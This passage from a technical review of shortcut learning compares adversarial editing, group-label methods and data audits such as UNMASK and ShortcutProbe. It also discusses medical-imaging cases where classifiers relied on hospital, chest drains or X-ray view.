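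In a simulation with one bad edit among 1,000 training examples, worst-group accuracy reached zero after 873 training steps. A moderate penalty on large weights let the model tolerate up to five bad edits, and a stronger one up to thirty. A genuine counterexample in the training data also helps, because it keeps the weight on the bird from disappearing. Edits can replace missing counterexamples, but a bad edit does the most damage in a dataset that has no counterexamples.

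### An adversary that learns its own edits

PEEL chooses from a list of edits. Alavi compared it with certified shortcut immunization (CSI), in which a neural network learns to make the edits itself. The network can recolour an image or blend in parts of another photograph. It is rewarded for edits that change the classifier's output and differ from earlier edits, and penalized for edits that cover much of the image. The validator is CLIP, a model that matches images to text. It accepts an edit if it assigns the true class a probability of at least 0.5 after the edit. The classifier then trains on the accepted edits.

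On the cats-and-dogs images with four shortcuts, the adversary learned to erase the animal, covering 70–99% of the image with almost the same pattern every time. CLIP still gave the true class a probability of about 0.53 to 0.60, because its only options were "cat" and "dog". Across all the edits Alavi checked, CLIP accepted 79% of those that altered the animal, and 92% of those that altered the bird in the watermarked version of Waterbirds.

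Alavi then repaired the design so that the adversary could no longer create new pixels and earned the novelty reward only if an edit also affected the classifier. Alavi also gave CLIP a stricter threshold of 0.8 and extra options such as "random noise", which serve the same purpose as Arthur's "don't know". These repairs stopped most of the destructive edits, but the remaining edits had little effect on the classifier.

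Even with a perfect validator, the adversary found no edit that affected the classifier more than a harmless change did in single runs on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. Yet an exact background swap changes 13% of a standard model's predictions on Waterbirds and 23% on UrbanCars. The penalty for large edits discourages this swap, because it alters about three quarters of the pixels in a bird picture. But removing the penalty did not help in three runs on the watermarked birds.

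One variant could change each pixel only by a limited amount, like the opponents in adversarial training. On the cats and dogs, it found two of the four shortcuts, a faint tint and a faint pattern of stripes, which were both weak enough to fit within that limit. It missed the solid corner patch and the coloured border, and worst-group accuracy stayed at zero.

These failures occurred in one design, which Alavi implemented as a baseline for PEEL. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation did better with a generator already trained to model realistic images, although an oracle checked its edits.

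### Edits and group labels compared

PEEL normally starts from a list of edits that someone has chosen. A version called MD-PEEL finds candidate edits by comparing images the classifier gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with images it classifies confidently. Other models describe the two sets and suggest differences, such as "a forest background". MD-PEEL then makes the edits with either an oracle library or an image generator. The library contains the operations that created the benchmark, including exact outlines of the birds and cars. The generator repaints the relevant part of the picture.

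Spawrious contains images of four dog breeds in different landscapes. In its one-to-one version, each breed mostly appears in one training landscape, and in its many-to-many version, each breed has two. Alavi reports the following worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Birds with watermark | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
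| Standard training | 66.5 | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| **Learned adversary** | | | | | | |
| CSI | 67.7 | 74.2 | 24.0 | 48.7 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| CSI, repaired | 67.6 | 76.9 | 28.3 | 48.3 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| **Oracle library** | | | | | | |
| PEEL, edits chosen by hand | 98.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | – | – | – |
| MD-PEEL | 98.0 | 93.5 | 94.1 | – | – | – |
| **Generated edits** | | | | | | |
| MD-PEEL | 78.9 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 | 73.2 | 46.5 |
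| **Group labels** | | | | | | |
| Group DRO | 85.6 | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 80.1 | 40.2 |
| JTT | 83.1 | 80.6 | 71.2 | 49.8 | 53.7 | 26.6 |
| DFR | 89.6 | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 71.9 | 44.1 |

The learned adversary barely improves on standard training. Its largest gain is 8 points, from the repaired version on UrbanCars. Group DRO gains 60 points on the same dataset.

With the oracle library, MD-PEEL beats every group-label method on all three benchmarks that have such a library. It leads DFR by 1.3 points on Waterbirds, 7.2 on UrbanCars and 8.4 on the watermarked birds. The methods had unequal information, however, because exact outlines show which pixels belong to the object in every image. The group-label methods also ran without individually tuned settings. JTT's 49.8% on CelebA is far below the 81.1% in its original paper, and Group DRO is about five points below its original result on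 Waterbirds.

With generated edits, MD-PEEL scores lower than DFR and Group DRO on the first four benchmarks in the table. On CelebA it does slightly worse than standard training. On one-to-one Spawrious it beats DFR but not Group DRO. It has the highest score on the many-to-many version, but its 2.4-point lead over DFR is based on three runs of each method.

Most of the loss comes from the image generator. It rarely damaged the bird or the car, but only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. In a preliminary test of three generators, none added or removed a watermark in more than 9% of attempts. The opponent can therefore fail to reach a shortcut even after someone has named it.

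MD-PEEL also depends on counterexamples, because it looks for shortcuts among the classifier's mistakes on validation images. On Waterbirds, whose validation set is rich in counterexamples, 93% of the landbirds MD-PEEL flagged as difficult were on water. In many-to-many Spawrious, the validation images had the same mix of landscapes as the training images, and the classifier made at most five mistakes per breed. In the one run Alavi examined in detail, none of the confirmed hypotheses named a landscape from the list of known shortcuts, although two mentioned the background in different terms.

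## Can a shortcut be exposed before the model uses it?

Morgana can exploit a shortcut only after Arthur has begun to rely on it, because showing him a patch of water doesn't help her if he treats it like a blank patch. She may still be able to stop his reliance from growing.

### A few rounds of the game

Suppose Arthur gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.10 on any patch that tells him nothing, and at first he treats water as such a patch. In each round, Merlin happens to send water from two waterbird pictures, and Morgana can send water from one landbird picture. If $p$ is the probability Arthur gives to "waterbird" when he sees water, Morgana's reward for sending it is $-\log(1-p)$. With $\gamma = 0.75$ and a step size of 2, each round changes the log-odds of $p$ by

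$$2\,\big[\,0.25\cdot 2\,(1-p)\; -\; 0.75\,p\,\big],$$

where the second term applies only if Morgana sends water.

| After round | $p$ with Morgana | Her reward for water | $p$ without Morgana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

In the first round, water scores no higher for Morgana than a blank patch, so she has no reason to send it, and nothing stops $p$ from doubling. From the second round on, water scores higher, so she sends it and $p$ levels off at 0.40. If Merlin then switches to parts of the bird, only Morgana still sends water, and $p$ falls below 0.10 within six rounds. Water then scores lower for her than a blank patch, so she stops sending it.

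In practice, Arthur may rely on a shortcut much more heavily by the time Morgana joins the training. In the census experiment, Wäldchen and colleagues trained Arthur alone for 100 passes through the data, then with the selectors for 20 passes. They started the game from the version of Arthur with the highest test accuracy, which favours a shortcut that also holds in the test data.

Supporters of the game can reply that Morgana can exploit even slight reliance on a shortcut, and that this reliance does little harm if training corrects it before deployment. A newly initialized network already responds a little differently to almost any two patches, so an opponent that searches well can find a difference to exploit from the start. This reply is convincing as long as the early reliance does no lasting damage.

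### How a shortcut can suppress the core feature

Early reliance could do lasting damage by keeping the network from learning the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that this can happen. Each input in their setting is a list of $d$ numbers, all either 1 or −1:

- The first two numbers determine the label, which is 1 if they differ and −1 if they match. This is the XOR rule. Neither number alone gives any information about the label.
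- The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of the examples, which are the counterexamples.
- The remaining numbers are random noise.

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains both layers of the network at once, using fresh examples at every step. The theorem covers very strong shortcuts, for which $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the input length $d$ grows. After about as many steps as a network needs to learn XOR without a shortcut, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on counterexamples.

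The shortcut wins because it has a head start. A single weight on the third number immediately lowers the loss, while the XOR rule requires a combination of two weights. Both features grow exponentially at first, but the extra push that gets the core feature started is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. The network soon predicts almost entirely from the shortcut. For most of the remaining training, the weight $w$ on the shortcut changes by roughly

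$$\Delta w \approx \eta\, w\,\big(1-\lambda-\psi(\bar\gamma)\big), \qquad \psi(\bar\gamma)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\gamma}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar\gamma$ measures how strongly the shortcut drives the output. The shortcut stops growing when $\psi(\bar\gamma)=1-\lambda$, where the network's confidence in the shortcut matches how often the shortcut is right. The core feature's growth rate shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, so the core feature grows more slowly when the shortcut is stronger.

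If $\lambda$ stays constant instead of shrinking, the core feature may recover. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with enough counterexamples, the weight on the shortcut rose and then fell, and several neurons picked up the XOR rule around step 500. For a simplified model of one neuron, they derive how long the core feature takes to overtake a shortcut that has stopped growing:

$$\tau^* = \frac{\log\big(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/c\big)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^*=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

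Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, and $c$ is the initial strength of the core feature. With $c = 0.01$, the formula gives:

| Counterexamples | Time until the core feature overtakes |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11 |
| 5% | 18 |
| 1% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 404 |

These times are only a rough guide, since a full simulation with 10% counterexamples still showed strong suppression of the core feature. But they suggest why an early opponent could help. Morgana repeatedly sends water from landbird pictures, which gives counterexamples more weight and should act like a larger $\lambda$. LaBonte and Muthukumar likewise expect balancing the groups to slow the initial growth of the shortcut.

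An attempt to expose a shortcut can also come too early. Just Train Twice looks for counterexamples among a first model's mistakes, and LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this model has to train long enough to learn the shortcut. Otherwise its mistakes may have little to do with the counterexamples. EIIL's reference model also has to learn the shortcut first.

### Why the learning signal fades

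In their work on generative classifiers, Li and colleagues describe a similar process in ordinary networks. Once a network uses a shortcut to classify most examples correctly and confidently, it learns little more from them.

Suppose 95 of 100 training pictures agree with the background rule. With the usual loss, each picture's pull on the classifier's score is $1-p$, where $p$ is now the probability of the right class. At the start, $p = 0.5$ for every picture, so the 95 ordinary pictures supply 95% of the pull. Suppose the classifier then learns the background rule and gives the ordinary pictures $p = 0.99$ and the five counterexamples $p = 0.01$. The total pull is now 0.95 from the ordinary pictures and 4.95 from the counterexamples. Most of the remaining pull therefore comes from five pictures, which a large network can memorize without learning to recognize birds.

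Li and colleagues measured this on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups act as a shortcut for predicting toxicity. In a standard classifier, the gradients from majority examples quickly vanished, while those from the minority group started high and later decayed. In the generative classifier, both groups kept producing gradients of similar size. Training the standard classifier to also predict the text of the comments did not help. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4% with this extra task and 35.7% without it, compared with 61.4% for the generative classifier.

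Models sometimes come to rely on the core feature more than the shortcut. In the coloured-digit experiment by Li and colleagues, who studied shortcuts with evolutionary game theory, shape eventually overtook colour. Smaller training batches weakened the bias towards colour, and random noise in the images strengthened it. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) reports that networks learn core features more slowly when the shortcut is simpler or stronger, but that the phases of learning the shortcut and the core feature sometimes overlap. It also finds that networks keep the shortcut in a separate part of the network even after fully learning the core feature. A shortcut exposed at that stage takes little work to correct, because retraining the last layer can shift weight from one part to the other. Correcting it takes much more work if the network has never learned the core feature.

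### Catching reliance early in training

No published experiment appears to log, step by step, both when a classifier starts to rely on a shortcut and when an opponent first detects it. Such a log would show how much the classifier must rely on the shortcut before an opponent can detect it, and how far the core feature has developed by then.

The closest evidence comes from a method that monitors the network, not from an adversary. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) tracks each image's *prediction depth*, the first layer after which the image's classification no longer changes. The classification at each layer comes from comparing the image's internal representation with those of other training images. If predictions for many images settle in the earliest layers, the network may have found an easy shortcut, and a heatmap can show a person which part of the image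 it uses. In all the paper's experiments, this signal appeared within two passes through the data.

The monitor detects easy features, which are not necessarily spurious. But ease does help predict which shortcuts cause harm. Murali and colleagues stacked two images, using the top one as a shortcut that always matched the label in training. They then blanked out the top image and tested the network on the bottom one:

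| Shortcut (mean depth) | Core feature (mean depth) | Accuracy on core feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95% |
| Digit (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75% |
| Photograph (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.30% |
| Digit (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 50.48% |

The network did not use a perfect shortcut when it was harder to learn than the core feature, but when the shortcut was easier to learn, accuracy on the core feature fell to chance. Difficulty also depends on the architecture, so a shortcut that one network relies on may be harmless to another. Inspecting the data alone therefore can't show which shortcuts a future model will use.

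### Auditing the data before training

A data audit can still list suspect patterns, even if no model relies on them. Someone proposes a pattern, checks which examples contain it, and tests whether it is associated with a label. One common measure is the *odds ratio*. The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds on water, so the odds of a waterbird there are 5.74. On land, it has 56 waterbirds and 3,498 landbirds, so the odds are 0.016. The odds ratio is therefore about 359, far above the value of 1 that would indicate no association.

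The bird itself, however, would have an infinite odds ratio because it matches the label in every image. An association test shows that a feature predicts the label, but someone still has to judge whether it should.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate most of this process for text. Their main test uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a classifier decides whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. They also use CivilComments. UNMASK works in four stages:

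1. **Proposals.** A language model reads small batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation".
2. **Executable checks.** Language models test and repair the code, and the program removes duplicates. It then runs the patterns on 5,000 examples and tests their association with each label, correcting for the large number of tests. An association must also hold up on a separate part of the sample.
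3. **Reliance.** The program looks at examples in which a pattern is present but the label is not the one it suggests. If a trained classifier predicts the suggested label unusually often, a language model rewrites some examples to remove the pattern and preserve the meaning. The pattern passes if this significantly lowers the probability of the suggested label.
4. **Correction.** The surviving patterns define groups for methods such as DFR, so nobody has to label the groups by hand.

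Only the first two stages can run before training. They do most of the narrowing down:

| Patterns remaining | Trained classifier needed? | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | No | 625 | 1,695 |
| After removing duplicate descriptions | No | 395 | 506 |
| With working code | No | 301 | 418 |
| After removing overlapping patterns | No | 172 | 223 |
| Selected by association tests | No | 10 | 10 |
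| Passed the reliance screen (BERT) | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Confirmed by edits (BERT) | Yes | 9 | 10 |
| Confirmed by edits (RoBERTa) | Yes | 6 | 10 |

The same ten MNLI patterns gave different results for BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models. No one could have found this difference by examining the data alone.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio on MNLI, 10.0, failed on both networks. It covers pairs with a word like "always" in the premise and one like "never" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association does not guarantee reliance. But removing the pattern lowered the probability of the label it suggests by 7.4 points on average, well over their 3-point threshold. The pattern probably failed because the result was not statistically significant, so the networks may still use it.

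### Reliance is not the same as spuriousness

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on two sets of film reviews, where the association tests selected words such as "superb" and "awful", which are legitimate evidence of a reviewer's opinion. The edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns that had enough examples to test, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as a sign that the third stage works as a filter. A simpler explanation is that an edit that keeps a review positive will replace "superb" with another word of praise, so the prediction should stay the same.

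The results on CivilComments suggest that the filter is less selective than this. Seven of the ten confirmed patterns are plausible shortcuts concerning race, religion, sexual orientation or related social issues. But the pattern with the largest effect is the use of derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Insults are surely part of what makes a comment toxic, so removing them may well make it less toxic. The third stage therefore shows that a classifier relies on a pattern, but the judgement that the pattern is spurious still comes from the language model that proposed it.

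The audit can also miss perfect shortcuts. An optional filter discards patterns that occur in nearly every example of a class, because they are assumed to be part of its definition. If every waterbird were pictured on water, this filter could discard the background. The reliance screen would also have no counterexamples, although edits could create them. UNMASK can't find shortcuts such as topic or writing style, which are difficult to express in short code.

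The patterns it did find helped correct the classifiers. On CivilComments, DFR with UNMASK's groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that DFR's inventors reported with hand-labelled groups. Single words chosen by their association with the label gave 64.8%, or 68.2% after the same statistical checks. But with another correction method, which trains the classifier alongside a simple model that sees only the suspected patterns, UNMASK's patterns did worse than the single words (66.0% against 69.3%).

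The best correction raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set designed to catch classifiers that rely on shared words in MNLI-style tasks. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained only 4.1 points.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages of UNMASK alone on RewardBench2, a collection of chatbot answers that people preferred or rejected. With no classifier to test, they found associations with length, formatting and apologetic refusals. In one of the collection's six parts, none of UNMASK's 95 candidates passed. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this could mean either that the data contain no surface shortcuts or that the code cannot express them.

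### Searching a model that is already trained

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) starts with a classifier that has already been trained. It freezes the classifier and collects held-out images that the classifier assigns to the same class, some correctly and some wrongly. If the classifier labels both a waterbird and a landbird "waterbird", the two images may share a feature that caused the error, such as water.

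A small program then searches the network's internal representation for a few directions that capture this shared feature. It keeps only the part of each image's representation that lies along those directions, and adjusts them until the last layer still predicts "waterbird" from that part alone. The researchers then retrain the last layer to minimize

$$\lambda\,\frac{L_{\text{images}}}{L_{\text{shortcuts}}},$$

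where the top loss measures errors on the full representations and the bottom one measures errors on the extracted parts. The ratio is small when the classifier recognizes the images but can no longer do so from the suspected shortcuts.

Worst-group accuracy improved on all of these datasets, without group labels for training or tuning:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
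| Standard training | 80.3% | 45.6% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| DFR, balanced by class only | 90.3% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.6% |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% | 83.4% | 74.3% | 79.9% |

The results depend heavily on which images are searched. When Zheng and colleagues searched the Waterbirds training images, accuracy barely improved, because the classifier already classified most of them correctly. The held-out images came from the balanced Waterbirds validation set, so the search had plenty of counterexamples. That balance also helps explain why DFR did almost as well there with only class labels.

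Some of the benefit may not come from finding shortcuts, because on chest X-rays, retraining with random directions worked better than retraining without any. The directions are also just lists of numbers, so unlike UNMASK's patterns, they don't show a person which feature the classifier was using.

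## Evidence from medical imaging

Researchers mostly found shortcuts in medical classifiers after training, by examining how the classifiers behaved. They often call the hospital, the scanner or the patient's sex a *confounder*, meaning a variable linked to both the image and the diagnosis. A confounder acts as a spurious feature if the classifier uses it and its link to the diagnosis does not hold where doctors will use the classifier.

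### A classifier that recognized the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested it on a third in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at the NIH (1.2%). They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

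| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH, pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The pooled score is higher than the score at either hospital because recognizing the hospital separates most sick patients from healthy ones. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of those without it. If each X-ray with pneumonia is paired with each one without, a rule that uses only the hospital therefore ranks about 73% of pairs correctly and ties on another 25%, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

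The network scored lower within each of the hospitals it was trained on than it did in Indiana, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 does not mean that it read X-rays worse there. The pooled figure of 0.931 was inflated, and scoring each hospital separately would have revealed this without any external data. The Indiana figure is also imprecise, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Zech and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test data and 0.732 on Indiana data. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641.

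Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. It responded strongly to the metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right, but it could identify the hospital without them. On average, 73% of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A network also distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from those of its emergency department without error. The researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand that the two departments used different makes of scanner, one of which stored its images with inverted colours.

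### Chest drains

In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a tube to drain it. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled the drains in the test set and compared the two subgroups:

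| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

Drains were present in 80% of the cases, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. A classifier most needs to find the untreated patients, since their condition can be life-threatening.

External data might not have exposed this shortcut. Other hospitals also treat pneumothorax with drains, so a model that detects drains could score well there too. Someone had to notice the pattern and label it.

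Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to automate the first step by clustering the network's internal representations of the test images. Among pneumothorax cases, drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few. On a set of bone X-rays, however, the clusters barely separated the subgroups that a radiologist had identified. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), clustering can fail because training tends to make a network discard variation that does not help its task, so the representation may not preserve the difference an auditor is looking for. Comparing recorded subgroups can also fail, because clinical records may not mention the property that causes the errors.

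A hidden shortcut can also look like a demographic bias. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found a significant difference between men and women in pneumothorax detection, but no significant difference after balancing the data by chest drains. It attributes a large part of the original gap to the drains, which were not equally common in the two sexes.

### COVID-19 classifiers

Many early COVID-19 datasets took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated a classifier trained on this kind of data, using 408 positive X-rays that others had gathered from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. It did well on new images from the same sources,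 but its performance fell by half on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Training on the Spanish X-rays instead did not solve the problem, even though those positives and negatives came from the same region.

The external test showed that something was wrong, and three further steps helped identify the cause:

1. Heatmaps of the pixels that influenced the predictions often highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image.
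2. A generative network learned to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and back. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, and it also changed the markers and borders.
3. The team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This moved the classifier's output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

The third step is the most convincing because it changes one suspected shortcut and measures the effect, whereas the generative network shows only which differences a classifier could use.

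DeGrave and colleagues also warn that external data can miss shortcuts. In both of their datasets, patient positioning differed in a similar way between positives and negatives, so a classifier that used it would gain accuracy on both. An external test exposes a shortcut only if its link to the diagnosis changes at the new hospital.

Auditors can check a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one suspect property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The audit found both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Someone still has to decide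 which properties to look for.

If all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another, Morgana would have no counterexamples, because arrows and similar annotations appeared only in the source of the positive X-rays. Training the network against an opponent that tries to predict the source would also fail, because removing information about the source would remove information about the diagnosis too. DeGrave and colleagues make the same objection to methods that train a network to ignore where its data came from.

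### An opponent that predicts the X-ray view

In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) trained a classifier against an opponent that targets one named confounder, the direction of the X-ray beam. In a frontal chest X-ray, the beam can pass from front to back (AP) or from back to front (PA). Doctors tend to use portable scanners, which produce AP images, for sicker patients, so pneumonia is usually more common in AP images. In CheXpert, a large collection from Stanford, pneumonia was more common in PA images (3.9%) than in AP images (2.1%).

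The opponent $g$ receives only the classifier's pneumonia score $s$, a single number, and predicts the view $v$ from it. The classifier $f$ tries to predict the pneumonia label $y$ from the image $x$ while making the opponent fail:

$$\min_f \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_f(y\mid x) + \log p_g(v\mid s)\big].$$

The opponent trains on the whole dataset between single steps of the classifier, so it stays close to its best reply. The method needs a view label for every training image but no data from the hospital where doctors will use the classifier. Janizek and colleagues trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a different hospital system:

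| Method | AUC on CheXpert | AUC on MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.791 ± 0.016 | 0.703 ± 0.016 |
| Adversary | 0.747 ± 0.013 | 0.739 ± 0.001 |
| View as an extra input | 0.793 ± 0.008 | 0.715 ± 0.016 |
| Equal pneumonia rates by deleting images | 0.684 ± 0.036 | 0.689 ± 0.024 |
| Reweighting | 0.685 ± 0.049 | 0.648 ± 0.038 |

The adversary raised the external AUC by 0.036 and lowered the internal AUC by 0.044. The evidence comes from three training runs and one external collection, but the external gain is large compared with the variation between runs.

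The two methods that balance the data did surprisingly badly. Deleting images to equalize the pneumonia rates removed 35% of the training set, which may explain why that method did badly. The reweighting formula would give pneumonia cases a weight of about 0.6 in PA images and about 1.1 in AP images, and leave healthy images almost unchanged. Such mild weights should not lower the internal AUC by 0.106, so the implementation may be the cause. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against group reweighting.

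The same kind of opponent can also expose a shortcut in a finished classifier. Networks could predict both the view and the patient's sex from an X-ray almost perfectly. Given only the score of a standard pneumonia classifier, the opponent could still predict the view, but it predicted sex no better than chance. Pneumonia was almost equally common in men and women in the data, so sex was of little use for predicting it.

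Janizek and colleagues then varied how much more common pneumonia was in one view than in the other:

| Ratio of pneumonia rates | Opponent's AUC for predicting the view | Classifier's AUC on MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.57 |

Some of the opponent's success is unavoidable, because even a perfect pneumonia score is correlated with the view when pneumonia rates differ between views. At 100 to 1, the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%, so a perfect yes-or-no score would have given the opponent an AUC of only 0.55. The rest of its success came from the classifier's reliance on the view or on something closely linked to it.

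Other teams have used related methods on brain scans. In *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020) argue that older remedies, such as matching patients or adjusting measurements beforehand, do not suit networks that extract their own features from whole images. Their method trains the network to find features that do not vary with the confounders. In *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI*, Leming, Das and Im (2023) used an adversarial network to remove demographic and technical confounders from 17,076 clinical scans. Detection of Alzheimer's disease improved when they combined this network with a method that excludes unfamiliar scans, so the improvement cannot be credited to the adversarial network alone.

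### An adversary compared with rebalancing

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested adversarial training under much stronger confounding. One task was to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in CheXpert X-rays. The confounder was the patient's sex, a natural feature, but Müller and Berens selected the images so that sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of them. The other task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans. Its confounder was artificial, a filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail and also matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. In the "inverted" test sets, the confounder pointed to the wrong diagnosis in 95% of images.

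The adversary predicted the confounder from the network's internal features, and gradient reversal trained the network to make that prediction fail. The rebalancing method repeated images that had rare combinations of diagnosis and confounder. Two other methods split the features into one part for the diagnosis and one for the confounder, and penalized statistical dependence between the parts. They measured dependence by distance correlation or by a neural estimate of mutual information. All of these methods need a confounder label for every training image.

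The table gives the AUC on the inverted test sets. The "leak" columns show how accurately a simple classifier could predict the confounder from the features used for the diagnosis; chance accuracy is 50%.

| Method | Effusion AUC | Sex leak | Drusen AUC | Filter leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversary | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
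| Adversary and rebalancing | 0.72 | 61% | 0.92 | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |

On X-rays, the adversary recovered less than half of what rebalancing did. One likely reason, as with Waterbirds, is that hiding the confounder from the adversary also hides much of the diagnosis. But this cannot be the only reason, because the adversary still scored below plain rebalancing after the data had been rebalanced. On the eye scans, the adversary scored slightly higher than rebalancing, but the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs.

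The leak columns are a poor measure of how much a model relies on a confounder. Rebalancing and the adversary left almost the same amount of information about sex in the features, yet the resulting models' AUCs on effusion differed by 0.20. A network can represent a confounder without using it in the diagnosis, as Janizek and colleagues' result on sex also suggests. An adversary that is given the final score therefore comes closer to testing reliance than one that is given the internal features.

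The mutual information method did well without rebalancing but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing. Every method's benefit also depended on the strength of the confounding. On the eye scans, the methods produced clear gains only when the filter matched the diagnosis at least about 90% of the time. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70–85%, but the adversary on its own got worse above 90%.

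### A teacher trained on clean images

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, assume someone can assemble a small set of images without the shortcut. They train a "teacher" network on this set, usually a fifth of the data. A "student" network then trains on the remaining images, which contain the shortcut, and a penalty keeps its predictions close to the teacher's. The penalty applies at intermediate layers as well as the output.

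The experiments used CheXpert X-rays to detect pneumothorax and ISIC 2017 photographs to detect malignant skin lesions. All the shortcuts were artificial: faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a square whose place varied. For shortcuts with a 95% link to the label, the next table shows how much higher a network's disease detection rate was, in percentage points, when the shortcut agreed with the label than when it did not, so lower is better.

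| Method | X-rays: noise | Fixed square | Moving square | Skin: noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.9 | 91.2 | 79.1 | 95.9 | 86.1 | 70.3 |
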